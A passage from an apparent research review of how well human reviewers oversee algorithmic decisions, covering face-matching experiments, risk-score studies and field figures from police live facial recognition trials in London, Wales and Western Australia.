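Unlike Howard and colleagues, Carragher and Hancock found that sensitivity rose, from 1.67 to 2.34 in the first experiment, while the algorithm's answers had no separate effect on the criterion. The two results are compatible. Leaning towards labels that are right half the time doesn't improve accuracy, but when the labels are right 97.6% of the time, it helps people sort more pairs correctly, which raises their measured sensitivity even if they are no better at comparing faces. Because the algorithm answered "same" for half the pairs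 and "different" for the other half, the shifts towards each answer would largely cancel out in an average criterion.

### Trust in the algorithm

Some people use an algorithm much better than others. In *Trust in automation and the accuracy of human–algorithm teams* (Carragher, Sturman and Hancock, 2024), 160 Americans judged 40 pairs of faces alone and 40 with an algorithm that was right 95% of the time. Their average accuracy rose from 82.2% alone to 91.3% with the algorithm. Before seeing its answers, 130 of them said they trusted the algorithm to help, and they improved more than the other 30.

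But participants who trusted the algorithm did worse when it was wrong. Each participant saw it make two mistakes. On those two pairs, participants who trusted it averaged 1.06 correct answers, compared with 1.33 for those who did not. Without the algorithm's answers, both groups got about 1.56 right on the equivalent pairs. The comparison was not part of the original plan and involves very few pairs, so it is only suggestive, though it shows how a manager could see a reviewer's overall accuracy rise while the reviewer became worse at catching the system's errors.

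With the algorithm's help, the average participant made about 3.5 mistakes in 40 pairs. The figures suggest that about 0.9 of these were algorithm mistakes the participant failed to correct, and the other 2.6 were on pairs the algorithm had judged correctly. The algorithm alone would have made fewer mistakes, 2 in total, but participants caught about half of those. Whether that is worth 2.6 new mistakes depends on how many of them are wrongly accepted matches and how many are only lost leads.

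Thirty-seven participants beat the algorithm's score of 95%, and 15 of them made no mistakes. Another 37 equalled it. Eight of these accepted every answer the algorithm gave, while another eight corrected both of its errors but overruled two correct answers. Accuracy scores alone would therefore not distinguish rubber-stamping from real checking. Participants who did at least as well as the algorithm tended to be good at matching faces already. Luck probably helped too, since each pair was worth 2.5 percentage points.

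Participants' confidence in their own ability was not significantly related to their accuracy. Only 12 of the 160 expected to improve on the algorithm, yet most participants overruled it.

### When wrong matches are rare

In most of these experiments, half of the pairs showed different people, but at a passport desk very few travellers carry someone else's passport. *Automated face recognition assists with low-prevalence face identity mismatches* (Mueller, Hancock and colleagues, 2024) cites an experiment by Papesh and Goldinger in which participants missed about 25% of different-person pairs when these made up half of the test. When only one pair in ten showed different people, participants missed nearly 50% of them.

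If this applied to face searches, a more accurate system could make its reviewer worse at catching wrong matches. Of 50 wrong matches, a reviewer who missed half would approve 25, compared with 12 or 13 for one who missed a quarter. The more accurate system might still lead to fewer wrongful approvals overall because it makes fewer errors. But police could not assume that a reviewer who did well in a test full of wrong matches would do as well at work.

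Which error becomes more likely should depend on which answer is rare. When few wanted people pass the camera, most live alerts can be false, so an officer may come to expect that the faces don't match and let a wanted person go. Passport staff who almost never find a duplicate on a candidate list could likewise miss one when it appears.

Mueller and colleagues tested people with a real algorithm that made no errors. They used 160 pairs of men's faces, with a mix of ethnicities similar to London's. Only 16 pairs showed different people. Participants rated each pair first without the algorithm's output and then with it. In one experiment, 54 people saw a similarity score from 0 to 1, with a threshold of 0.5. In another, 56 people saw only "match" or "mismatch".

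Sensitivity improved by about the same amount in both experiments, but the criterion differed. People who saw only "match" or "mismatch" leaned more towards "match" and made more errors on pairs showing different people. Their unaided ratings quickly moved in the same direction, so the long run of "match" answers seems to have influenced how they judged the next pair before they saw the algorithm's output.

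The scores also helped people decide how much weight to give the algorithm. People who saw the scores changed their confidence less when a pair's score was close to the threshold, while people who saw only the algorithm's answer changed theirs by about the same amount whether or not the score was close.

This is reasonable evidence for showing reviewers more than a yes or no, but the researchers ran the experiments one after the other instead of assigning people to them at random. The algorithm also never made a mistake, so they could not test whether a score helps people catch one. Carragher and Hancock's participants did not become significantly more accurate with a score, which fits the finding that scores affect how readily people call two faces a match more than how well they tell matches from mismatches.

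None of Mueller and colleagues' participants got every pair right, although they knew that the algorithm had been over 99.9% accurate in similar tests. *Benchmarking automation-aided performance in a forensic face matching task*, by Bartlett, Carragher and colleagues, compared Carragher and Hancock's results with statistical models of how two sources might combine their judgements. According to Mueller and colleagues, Carragher and Hancock's participants performed like some of the least efficient models.

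One reason may be that people and algorithms disagree about which faces look alike. When 111 other participants rated how alike the faces in the same pairs looked, their ratings correlated at only about 0.5 with the algorithm's scores. This disagreement is useful if people overrule the algorithm where their judgment is better, but it can also lead them to reject a correct answer because it looks wrong to them.

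### Specialists and separate judgements

*Face recognition accuracy of forensic examiners, superrecognizers, and face recognition algorithms* (Phillips, Yates and colleagues, 2018) compared five groups of people with four algorithms on difficult face pairs. Specialists and fingerprint examiners had three months to finish the test, while students did it in a single session. Everyone rated each pair on a seven-point scale from −3 (strong support for different people) to +3 (strong support for the same person).

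The researchers measured accuracy by the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a randomly chosen same-person pair gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen different-person pair. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. The AUC does not depend on where people set their cutoff for saying "same", so it measures how well they can tell faces apart.

| Group | Number of people | Median AUC |
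|---|---|---|
| Forensic facial examiners | 57 | 0.93 |
| Staff with training in quicker face comparisons | 30 | 0.87 |
| Super-recognisers | 13 | 0.83 |
| Fingerprint examiners | 53 | 0.76 |
| Students | 31 | 0.68 |

The differences between the three specialist groups were not statistically significant, and each group had at least one member who did worse than the median student. A job title is therefore weak evidence that a particular reviewer is good at the task.

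The algorithms improved quickly. One from 2015 scored 0.68, the same as the median student, and the best one from 2017 scored 0.96, slightly above the median examiner. By 2024, many of the top algorithms were over 99.9% accurate on standard sets of high-quality images, according to Carragher and colleagues. They caution that such tests often compare every face with every other, so many pairs look nothing alike, whereas psychologists choose pairs of faces that are hard to tell apart.

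Phillips and colleagues also averaged ratings across judges. When they averaged one examiner's ratings with the best algorithm's, the median AUC was 1.0, higher than for two examiners. Combining four examiners or three super-recognisers also produced a median of 1.0. Ten students together reached only 0.88, less than a typical examiner working alone.

Here people and an algorithm together did better than either alone, which Carragher and Hancock's average participants did not. This may be because the examiners made their judgements without knowing the algorithm's answer, so their errors could differ from the algorithm's and averaging could cancel some of them out. But the examiners were also far more skilled than people from an online panel and had months instead of minutes. Averaging also gives the algorithm's answer a fixed weight, while a person can ignore it. A fair test of whether independent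 judgement helps would give the same reviewers the same pairs, with and without the algorithm's answer, and combine the results by the same rule.

Someone must also decide how high an average rating must be before police act. Hahn, Tang and colleagues (2022), in *Forensic facial examiners versus super-recognizers*, found that examiners used the full range of the rating scale, while super-recognisers' answers clustered near the confident ends. A "+3" may therefore mean different things from different people.

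### What laboratory tasks leave out

Most of these participants could look at the faces for as long as they liked, but an officer may have only moments before a passer-by is gone. In *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task*, Hua, Hancock and Carragher (2025) showed 129 people pairs of faces for 2, 5 or 10 seconds. The participants gave an answer, saw the decision of an algorithm that was right 92.3% of the time, and then gave a final answer. The algorithm improved their accuracy most when they had the least time, but on average they still did worse than the algorithm alone. When the algorithm was wrong, accuracy fell between the first and final answers at every time limit, so people can be misled even after giving their own answer.

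That evidence is fairly new and not yet strong. An earlier version of the experiment, with an easier test, showed the same pattern but no statistically significant effect. The algorithm made only two mistakes at each time limit, so the experiment is better evidence of people's general reliance on the algorithm than of how often they catch its errors when hurried.

Long sessions may matter as much as short deadlines. In Carragher and Hancock's experiments, people became more willing to say "same" in the second half, including those without help from an algorithm. Fysh and Bindemann cite research in which people became worse, over a single long session, at spotting when two faces belonged to different people. A reviewer could therefore approve more wrong matches late in a shift even if the software has not changed.

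The experiments also lack real consequences. Carragher and Hancock paid participants £2.50, and a wrong answer could not send anyone to jail. Real officers may take more care, although White and colleagues' passport staff did no better than untrained people at a task from their own job. Higher stakes could also change how close a likeness officers require, making them say "same" more readily if they fear letting a dangerous man escape, or less readily if they fear a wrongful arrest. Better motivation would not necessarily make them better at telling faces apart.

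Finally, participants usually had only the photographs. An officer who meets the person has more information, so the laboratory results are a better guide to desk searches than to live alerts. A detective may also have details from the investigation, but these can distort the comparison. Stewart and Kukucka (2025), in *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches*, asked 149 people to compare a picture of a criminal with three candidates. In one task, the researchers randomly assigned each candidate a confidence score, and participants thought the one with a high score looked most like the criminal, which suggests that similarity scores can mislead reviewers.

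In the other task, each candidate came with random biographical details. Participants thought the candidate whose details suggested guilt looked most like the criminal, and they misidentified that candidate most often. A detective who reads a man's criminal record before comparing the faces might see a stronger likeness because of it, and then count the record and the likeness as separate reasons to arrest him.

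## Experiments on officials who receive algorithmic advice

An American judge deciding whether to release a defendant before trial may see a score that estimates how likely the defendant is to miss court or be arrested again. Researchers who have run experiments on decisions like this disagree about whether people rely on algorithms too much or too little.

### Deference and selective acceptance

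In *Human–AI interactions in public sector decision making*, Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2023) tested for two biases in the Netherlands, automation bias and selective adherence. Selective adherence is their term for a tendency to accept advice more readily when it fits a stereotype.

In the first experiment, 605 people saw a prediction of a teacher's performance and other evidence that contradicted it. Some learned that the prediction came from an algorithm, others that it came from a human expert. Participants did not follow the algorithm more often than the expert, which is evidence against the idea that people defer to machines as such. A second experiment, with 904 people, had the same result and also varied the teacher's ethnic background. Participants were more inclined to accept a prediction of poor performance if the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped minority, and again the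 source of the prediction made no significant difference.

The third experiment involved 1,345 civil servants and took place shortly after a scandal in which Dutch authorities had relied on a discriminatory algorithm to investigate childcare benefits. It found neither bias. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest that the scandal had made civil servants more alert to discrimination. That is plausible, but without a group of civil servants tested before the scandal, we can't tell whether the scandal or their profession made the difference.

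These experiments are good evidence that people don't defer more to machines than to other people. They are weaker evidence that people weigh contrary evidence properly, because participants could have overtrusted the algorithm and the expert equally. In Howard and colleagues' face-matching experiment, labels from a computer and labels from other people biased participants' answers equally.

Police officers may accept advice selectively for a different reason. Selten, Robeer and Grimmelikhuijsen (2023), in *‘Just like I thought’*, gave Dutch officers recommendations from a realistic mock-up of a predictive policing system. The officers trusted and followed recommendations that agreed with their professional intuition, and explaining the recommendations did not affect their trust. Officers who judge advice this way can stop a bad recommendation that feels wrong, but they may also reject a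 good one, and they are unlikely to question a bad one that confirms a suspicion.

### Risk scores in pretrial and lending decisions

In *The Principles and Limits of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making*, Green and Chen (2019) proposed three standards for people who use an algorithm. These users should predict more accurately than they would alone, judge correctly how reliable they and the algorithm are, and show no bias by race or sex.

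To test these standards, Green and Chen built a risk score from the records of 47,141 American defendants who had been arrested between 1990 and 2009 and released before trial. Of these, 29.8% had missed court or been arrested again. The score used age, type of offence, previous arrests and convictions, and any earlier failure to appear, but not race or gender. They built a similar score for loan applicants. They then recruited members of the public through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, to make predictions with the scores presented in several ways.

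Almost every version made the predictions more accurate. But participants could not judge how accurate they or the score were, did not rely on the score more when it performed better, and showed racial bias in how they used it. In an earlier experiment by the same researchers, when the defendant was black, participants were 36.4% more likely to predict a higher risk than the score did and 21.5% less likely to predict a lower one. Even if an algorithm leaves out race, race can still affect the decision when the person using the algorithm can see the defendant's race.

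The participants were not judges, and Green and Chen caution against assuming that judges behave the same way. The records also cover only defendants whom a court had released, because nobody knows what the others would have done if released. The scoring technology is now mostly of historical interest, but a more accurate score would not necessarily change how people respond to a defendant's race.

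A score can also change how much weight people give to risk. In Green and Chen's *Algorithmic Risk Assessments Can Alter Human Decision-Making Processes in High-Stakes Government Contexts* (2020), 2,140 members of the public predicted risks and decided whether to release defendants or approve government loans. The score measures only risk, but people making bail decisions must also consider the defendant's liberty. Participants who saw the score became more sensitive to increases in risk, which raised the racial disparity in detention by 1.9%. In the loan task, they became more cautious and gave out 8.3% less aid. Their predictions improved, so testing accuracy alone would not have revealed the problem.

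### A fair system and a discriminatory one

Article 14 of the AI Act requires human oversight partly to prevent discrimination, and the European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested whether it does. In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues (2024) first had 528 people in Italy and Germany add up numbers for five minutes and play a game in which they could repay borrowed money or keep it. In summer 2023, 1,411 human resources and banking professionals then chose whom to "hire" or "lend to" from 12 pairs of these people. The professionals' pay depended on how well one of their chosen applicants had performed.

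The researchers divided the professionals into three groups. One group of 460 decided alone, and 474 saw grades from a "fair" system that ignored gender and nationality. The other 477 saw grades from a "generic" system that used both. Its grades strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. The researchers told this group that relying on the system might lead them to discriminate.

The professionals followed both systems to the same extent, but they did not follow either very much. Even when the grades of two applicants differed by two points, they chose the better-graded one only about 55% of the time, barely above the 50% expected by chance. Most would have earned significantly more by following every recommendation. Gaudeul and colleagues therefore conclude that the professionals showed algorithm aversion, the tendency to reject an algorithm's advice even when it is more reliable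 than one's own judgement.

The generic system still changed who was chosen. Professionals who decided alone slightly favoured women. With the fair system this preference disappeared, and with the generic system they discriminated against women. A system can have this effect even if people often ignore it, because its influence is always in the same direction. Suppose reviewers who choose between a man and a woman pick the woman in 520 of 1,000 pairs without advice, and in 470 with it. The advice changed the outcome in only 5% of the pairs, but it turned a small advantage for women into a disadvantage. A high override rate would therefore be poor evidence that reviewers had removed a system's bias.

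The experiment provides less support for selective acceptance. The researchers conclude that professionals overrode the fair system to suit their own preferences. Those preferences affected their choices, but no more strongly with either system than without one.

In follow-up interviews and workshops, 13 of the professionals said they put their company's interests ahead of their own view of fairness and wanted clearer guidance on when to override the system. None of the participants took part as public officials, who have different duties, but a police officer might defer in the same way to a force that wants more arrests.

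### Experience with AI

Reviewers might use a system better if they knew more about AI. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) expected that people who know nothing about AI may distrust it, those who know a little may trust it too much, and those who know a lot may better judge when to doubt it.

In 2022, about 9,000 adults in nine countries tried to tell whether aircraft in pictures were friendly or enemy. They had 7 or 10 seconds for each picture, and part of the plane was hidden. In most rounds they then received advice, randomly right or wrong, from an AI system or a human analyst, and could change their answer. After advice from the AI, the probability that they changed it was 20% for people with the least background in AI, 25% for those with slightly more, and 16% for those with the most.

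This fits the theory, but changing an answer is not necessarily a mistake, because the advice was often right. Few people were also at the top of the index, which runs from 0 to 1. Three-quarters of participants scored below about 0.31, and only 25 people answered both questions about AI correctly. Participants were also poor at telling the planes apart, so they had little reason to prefer their own answers to the advice. They got an average of 2.65 out of 5 practice pictures right, when guessing would have produced 2.5.

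In May 2025, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. The researchers estimate that in the easier rounds, where a careful person could work out the right answer, wrong AI advice led cadets to change to a wrong answer 8.3% of the time, compared with 18.2% for the civilians.

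Kahn and colleagues accept that they cannot prove the cadets' training caused the difference, since the groups also differed in other ways. The cadets got 77% of the practice pictures right and the civilians only 52%. The difference in the test itself remained after the researchers adjusted for practice scores, age, sex and background in AI. But the cadets all came from one country, while the civilians came from nine. The cadets also took the test three years later and had volunteered in return for course credit.

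The cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when told that the adviser had been extensively tested as when told that it was still in testing. Kahn and colleagues see this as well-calibrated trust. But the "extensively tested" adviser was right no more often than the other, because the researchers had set the accuracy of the advice at random. The cadets were responding sensibly to what they had been told, so a misleading claim about a system's accuracy could probably influence them too.

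They were not noticeably better at accepting good advice. The researchers report "algorithm aversion" in about 45% of rounds for both groups, but this figure is hard to interpret because only about half of the rounds contained correct advice. It probably includes many rounds in which participants already had the right answer and had no reason to change it.

### When a person improves on the machine

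Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, combined the results of 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. On average, people working with AI did better than people working alone (Hedges' *g* = 0.64, measured in standard deviations), but worse than the better of people alone and AI alone (*g* = −0.23, 95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07).

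People working with an AI did better than either alone when people were better than the AI at the task (*g* = 0.46), but worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (*g* = −0.54). One set of experiments used AI systems that were each right 73% of the time. People identified 81% of birds correctly alone and 90% with the AI. At detecting fake hotel reviews, they were right 55% of the time alone and 69% with the AI, which was still less accurate than the AI alone. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at knowing when to trust their own judgment.

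Some arithmetic helps explain why a good system is hard to improve. Suppose a system chooses between two answers and is right with probability *q*. A reviewer corrects a share *C* of its wrong answers but overturns a share *S* of its right ones. Their combined accuracy is

*q* + (1 − *q*)*C* − *qS*

The reviewer improves accuracy only if (1 − *q*)*C* is greater than *qS*, which means *C*/*S* must be greater than *q*/(1 − *q*). If the system is right 73% of the time, the reviewer has to be more than 2.7 times as likely to overturn a wrong answer as a right one. At 95% accuracy the ratio has to exceed 19, and at 99% it has to exceed 99. Many of the systems in these experiments are now out of date, and more accurate systems raise the ratio the reviewer has to reach.

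Neither explanations nor information about the AI's confidence made a significant difference on average, although the European Data Protection Supervisor recommends confidence scores. Results varied widely between experiments, so the average is a poor guide to any particular system. In more than 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's input. Other arrangements may work better. The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes an analysis of more than 40,000 diagnoses in which groups of people and AI systems were more accurate than either alone, because the people and the AI made different errors that cancelled out.

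### Why the results conflict

Part of the disagreement comes from differences in how often the advice is right. If 95 of 100 recommendations are correct, a person who follows 70% of them at random will, on average, reject 28.5 good ones and follow 3.5 bad ones, which looks like algorithm aversion. If only 50 are correct, the same person will reject 15 good ones and follow 35 bad ones, which looks like automation bias.

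Researchers also measure different things. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc compared trust in an algorithm with trust in an expert, Gaudeul and colleagues looked at how often people followed grades, and Horowitz and Kahn counted changed answers. Even a simple count of agreement can mislead, because people sometimes agree with an algorithm for their own reasons. *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (2025) models a judge who has a default decision and responds to the algorithm with some probability *J*. If the judge's default would match the algorithm in a share *a* of cases, and the judge follows it whenever *J* applies, the total agreement is

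*A* = *J* + (1 − *J*)*a*

A judge with *J* = 25% would agree with the algorithm 85% of the time if *a* were 80%, but 62.5% of the time if *a* were 50%. To estimate *J*, researchers need to know what the judge would have decided without advice. *J* is not a fixed trait of the judge, because the design of the experiment can affect it too.

An expert job title matters less than skill at the task. Vaccaro and colleagues found no significant difference between types of participant, but a large one between people who were better than the AI at the task and people who were not. Working conditions may also matter. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020) cites research that links automation bias to complex tasks and time pressure, and that finds less of it among people who are accountable to others. Elected judges may have to defend their decisions in public, unlike volunteers in online experiments.

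Feedback could help people learn when to doubt a system, but only if they receive it and can use it. The professionals in the Joint Research Centre's experiment complained that they never found out whether their choices were right. *AI Act should mandate human oversight tests*, published in The Parliament Magazine, reports an experiment in which people did not learn to disregard poor advice over several rounds, even when given an explanation of how the algorithm worked. The German economic research institute ZEW (2023) therefore proposed that regulators require tests of whether oversight works and whether feedback improves it.

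### What carries over to face matching

The percentages from these experiments don't apply to face matching because the tasks are too different. Officers who can see both faces may recognise a bad match, even though Green and Chen's participants could not recognise a bad risk score. Carragher and Hancock's participants lost little accuracy when an algorithm was wrong nearly half the time.

Selective acceptance is more likely to carry over to live facial recognition, since officers can see a person's race and may know about a criminal record. It could create a disparity even where the software has none. Suppose a system produces 20 false alerts each for equally large groups of Black and white passers-by. If officers reject 80% of the false alerts for white people but only 60% of those for Black people, they will wrongly stop four white people and eight Black people. None of these experiments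 tested for selective acceptance in live facial recognition, but a police force could check for it by comparing how often officers reject false alerts for each group.

How well a reviewer must distinguish wrong matches from correct ones to improve an accurate system depends on how harmful each kind of error is. Suppose 95% of the matches that reach a reviewer are correct. If accepting a wrong match and rejecting a correct one are equally harmful, review reduces harm only if the reviewer is more than 19 times as likely to reject a wrong match as a correct one. If accepting a wrong match is ten times as harmful, the reviewer has to be only more than 1.9 times as likely.

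Officers who review face matches, like judges who decide bail, find out about some kinds of mistakes more often than others. A judge who detains a defendant never learns whether that person would have returned to court. An officer who stops someone after an alert usually finds out whether the match was right, but an officer who rejects an alert may never find out, and so seldom learns from rejecting a correct match.

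## Field studies and published figures from systems in use

When police stop someone after a live facial recognition alert, an identity check usually shows whether the match was correct. Fussey and Murray (2019) used the results of such checks in *Independent Report on the London Metropolitan Police Service’s Trial* to examine how well officers had judged each alert.

The Metropolitan Police ran ten trial deployments in public places between 2016 and 2019. Fussey observed the last six, from June 2018 to February 2019, mostly from the control room, usually in a van. Officers there compared each camera image with the watchlist picture and decided whether the match was credible "on the balance of probability". If it was, they radioed a description to colleagues on the street, who stopped the person and checked their documents or fingerprints.

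### What officers did with 42 alerts

The system produced 42 alerts that officers could act on. They rejected 16 and tried to stop the person flagged in each of the other 26, but lost sight of four. Of the 22 people they stopped, 14 were not the person on the watchlist.

| Deployment | Alerts | Rejected | Person lost | Stopped, wrong match | Stopped, correct match |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stratford, June 2018 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
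| Stratford, July 2018 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Soho, 17 December 2018 | 5 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Soho, 18 December 2018 | 9 | 6 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Romford, January 2019 | 8 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Romford, February 2019 | 15 | 6 | 1 | 5 | 3 |
| Total | 42 | 16 | 4 | 14 | 8 |

Nobody checked the identities of the 16 people whose alerts officers rejected, so some of those matches may have been correct. If all 16 were wrong, officers rejected 16 of 30 wrong matches (53%) and approved the other 14 (47%), leaving aside the four people they lost. If any of the 16 were correct, officers approved a larger share of the wrong matches. In Howard and colleagues' experiment, volunteers accepted 25% of different-person pairs labeled "same person", but they had no crowd to watch and no deadline.

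The review still helped. Assuming again that all 16 rejections were right, 21% of the stops would have been correct without it, instead of 36%.

At Stratford, officers accepted all five matches, all of which were wrong. Their briefings had stressed human judgement, but one officer had also called the technology "100% effective in spotting those uploaded into the system". Officers first rejected a match midway through the third deployment, when the watchlist picture showed a much older woman. From that deployment on, they rejected 16 of 37 alerts. Fussey and Murray noticed the officers growing more confident, although the locations, watchlists and equipment had changed too.

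The similarity scores suggest that a threshold higher than the 0.55 used throughout might have done more to prevent wrong stops than the reviewers did. Fussey and Murray list scores for all eight correct stops and for the nine wrong ones at Soho and Romford. None of those nine scored above 0.60, while six of the eight correct matches scored 0.61 or more, so a threshold of 0.61 would have prevented all nine wrong stops and lost two correct ones. That figure is chosen with hindsight, and 17 stops are too few to set a threshold, but the comparison shows how much of the reviewers' work resulted from a threshold someone else had chosen.

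Even a correct match did not always justify a stop. One man at Romford was the person on the watchlist, but the courts had already dealt with his case and he was no longer wanted, which a more careful comparison of the two faces could not have revealed.

### How a presumption to intervene arose

Fussey and Murray found a "presumption to intervene", meaning officers tended to stop people when in doubt. This tendency came mostly from how the teams worked, and nobody had ordered it.

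Officers in the control room sometimes radioed a person's description to the street team while they were still comparing the pictures. This gave them more time to think and the street team a better chance of finding the person. But each time, the street team tried to stop the person, even when the control room later rejected the match. The message could have meant that the team should only watch the person until the control room decided, but the teams had no clear way to tell this from an instruction to stop them.

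At Romford, street officers also carried handheld devices that received each alert at the same time as the control room. The police intended this as a second check, but the street officers never rejected a match that the control room had accepted, and they often stopped people whose matches it had rejected. The devices also showed possible matches that scored below the threshold.

A second reviewer makes mistaken stops more likely if they can approve a stop the first reviewer rejected but can't block one the first approved. Suppose each reviewer independently misses 30% of wrong matches. Then 51% of wrong matches (1 − 0.7²) lead to a stop if either reviewer can approve it, compared with 9% if both must.

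Street officers made the final decision to stop someone at least five times during the last deployment. Two of those stops were correct and led to arrests, including one where the control room had rejected the match. The other three were wrong. In one of them, five plainclothes officers surrounded a 14-year-old boy in school uniform and led him by the wrists to a side street. The control room judged the match not credible only after the officers had stopped him.

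During the last deployment, the team in the van adopted a policy of stopping the person flagged whenever its members disagreed. The Metropolitan Police's later policy leaves the decision to an officer on the ground and does not require a stop when opinion is split.

Time pressure made all this worse. At Stratford, the street team stood so close to the cameras that a person would walk past them within seconds of an alert. In Leicester Square, the radio and tablets failed, so an officer decided almost instantly and ran after a man himself. Fussey, Davies and Innes report in *‘Assisted’ Facial Recognition and the Reinvention of Suspicion and Discretion* that a calmer look at the pictures showed that only the man on the watchlist had moles on his face, and that the two men's eyes were different colours.

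Slower decisions were not always better. In Soho, an officer in the control room was concluding that a match was wrong because the two faces seemed too far apart in age, but a colleague had already left the van and stopped the man. The match was correct, and it was the only one officers confirmed that day. They would have missed it if the colleague had waited for the control room's decision.

Boredom may also have played a part. The second Stratford deployment lasted ten hours and produced a single alert, which matched a woman to someone listed for serious firearms offences. Officers rushed to find her in the shopping centre, but the match was wrong. Fussey and colleagues suggest that after a long, dull shift, officers welcome an alert as a chance to act. One case cannot establish that, and Fussey and Murray recommend measuring whether officers accept more matches after long periods of inactivity.

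### Different habits in South Wales

South Wales Police used software from the same manufacturer, but its officers accepted a smaller share of alerts than the 62% accepted in the London trials. At the Champions League football final in Cardiff in 2017, they accepted 78 of 2,632 alerts, or 3%. Many of the watchlist pictures were of poor quality, and the system produced many bad matches with low scores. Across the other South Wales deployments to March 2018, officers accepted 80 of 268 alerts, or 30%.

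The share of alerts that officers accepted varied greatly between events. They accepted 5 of 60 at a boxing match and all 6 at a Liam Gallagher concert. The force raised its threshold from 0.55 to 0.59 and changed its algorithm during the trials, so the reviewers did not face the same task each time.

These figures show that officers don't automatically defer to facial recognition. They don't show that the Welsh officers were better at judging faces, because the published South Wales figures lack the identity checks that established whether the London matches were correct. Rejecting thousands of poor matches is also easier than rejecting one good lookalike. When officers disagreed, those in London always tried to stop the person, but those in South Wales did not always do so.

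Fussey and colleagues also saw the software's output influence the officers' judgement. Trainers in South Wales told operators to ignore the similarity scores and look at the pictures, but operators often read high scores aloud. In London, a high score swayed officers towards a stop on several occasions. Some operators also considered the offence on the watchlist, which has no bearing on whether two faces match. An operator whose van had produced no correct alerts began to trust the system less, while colleagues elsewhere in Cardiff were making arrests with it.

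Both studies have limits. Officers knew that researchers were watching, which may have made them more careful. South Wales Police funded the Welsh study, while a public research council funded the London one. The algorithms are now old, so the error rates are a poor guide to current systems, but the problems with radios, crowds and split opinions depend less on the algorithm.

### Recent British figures

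The Metropolitan Police's live facial recognition deployments led to 962 arrests between September 2024 and September 2025, according to the force's *Live Facial Recognition helping to make the capital safer* (2025). The force counted ten false alerts from more than three million faces, a rate of 0.0003%, and none led to an arrest, according to the BBC's *No arrests from false facial recognition alerts*.

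Eight of the ten false alerts involved people from Black ethnic backgrounds. The force said that the sample was very small and the imbalance was not statistically significant. Whether it was significant depends heavily on what share of the people who walked past the cameras were Black. If everyone faced the same risk of a false alert, eight or more of the ten would involve Black people about 5% of the time if half of those passing were Black, and about 0.04% of the time if a quarter were.

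Other figures seem to contradict the low error rate. *The unchecked expansion of live facial recognition technology in London* (Garbett, 2026) reports that in 2025 police stopped 925 people after alerts and took no further action, compared with 1,130 arrests. Zoë Garbett, a Green Party member of the London Assembly, wants police to stop using the technology. But the Metropolitan Police Commissioner, Sir Mark Rowley, gave a figure of 12 false alerts for "last year" in the force's *Met wins judicial review over use of live facial recognition*, published after the court's ruling in 2026.

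Both figures can be right, because the software may have correctly recognised someone who was on the watchlist for a court order they were obeying, or someone whose entry was out of date. Most of the 925 stops were therefore probably not face-matching errors, but they still disrupted people's day. The Mayor told Garbett that police do not have to record such a stop, so outsiders would struggle to find out what happened in each one.

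Together, the 2025 figures suggest about 12 false alerts for some 2,055 people police stopped. An officer who approved every alert without looking would have been right more than 99% of the time. The low error rate benefits passers-by, but it leaves very few cases that could show whether officers were checking.

From October 2025 to March 2026, the Metropolitan Police ran a pilot in Croydon town centre, south London, with cameras fixed to lampposts instead of a van. In *Met makes one arrest every 35 minutes during live facial recognition pilot* (2026), the force reported more than 170 arrests and a 10.5% fall in crime. Neither figure measures how well people checked the alerts. Staff monitored the cameras remotely while other officers waited on the street, so the first person to see an alert could not look at the passer-by directly.

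The force reported that its cameras scanned almost half a million faces and produced one false alert. Statewatch, a civil liberties organisation, noted in *England* (2026) that the force had not released the full evaluation, so outsiders could not verify the claim. The force told Statewatch that its next annual report would cover the project and appear around October 2026. Even if the count is right, one false alert is far too few to estimate how often reviewers would catch them.

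Sussex Police called its facial recognition system "100 percent" accurate after 61 alerts in three months with no false positives, according to Biometric Update's *London police says facial recognition contributed to murder rate drop*. If that is correct, its officers had no false alerts to catch.

### The Western Australian trial

Police in Western Australia scanned 1.38 million faces in a five-month trial in 2026. They recorded 292 alerts, nine of them incorrect, and 122 arrests across 43 locations, according to EconoTimes' *Western Australia Facial Recognition Trial Reports 122 Arrests, Alert Links Unspecified* (2026). Officers had to verify every alert manually before acting and could not arrest anyone based on a match alone, according to Biometric Update's *Western Australia’s LFR trial draws criticism over privacy risks, limited consultation*.

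Radar Digital's *Facial recognition in Australia* (2026) reports that the nine errors were 0.00065% of the scans but 3.08% of the alerts, or about one in 32. The first figure describes the risk to a passer-by, but the second is more relevant to the reviewer, who sees only the alerts.

The totals do not show how many of the nine errors officers caught before stopping someone. Officers may have recognised all nine on the screen and left those people alone, or they may have stopped all nine and discovered the mistakes from their identity documents, in which case the review caught nothing. Both possibilities fit a rule that officers verify every alert. The WA Police Force's *Live Facial Recognition Technology* links to a register of deployments and statistics for each district, which is the natural place to publish the missing numbers.

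### Counting alerts and interventions separately

A log can show that a reviewer stopped an error only if it counts false alerts separately from the interventions that followed them. If police record ten false alerts and three interventions after them, seven false alerts led to no intervention. Subtracting interventions from correct alerts in the same way gives the number of wanted people the police failed to approach, whether because a reviewer rejected the match or because the person got away.

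A UK government log for the Welsh ferry port of Holyhead, *Live facial recognition deployment in November 2025*, lists alerts and interventions separately for correct and incorrect matches. Across 18 entries from November 2025 and February 2026, the cameras scanned about 10,300 faces and produced two alerts. Both were correct and led to an intervention.

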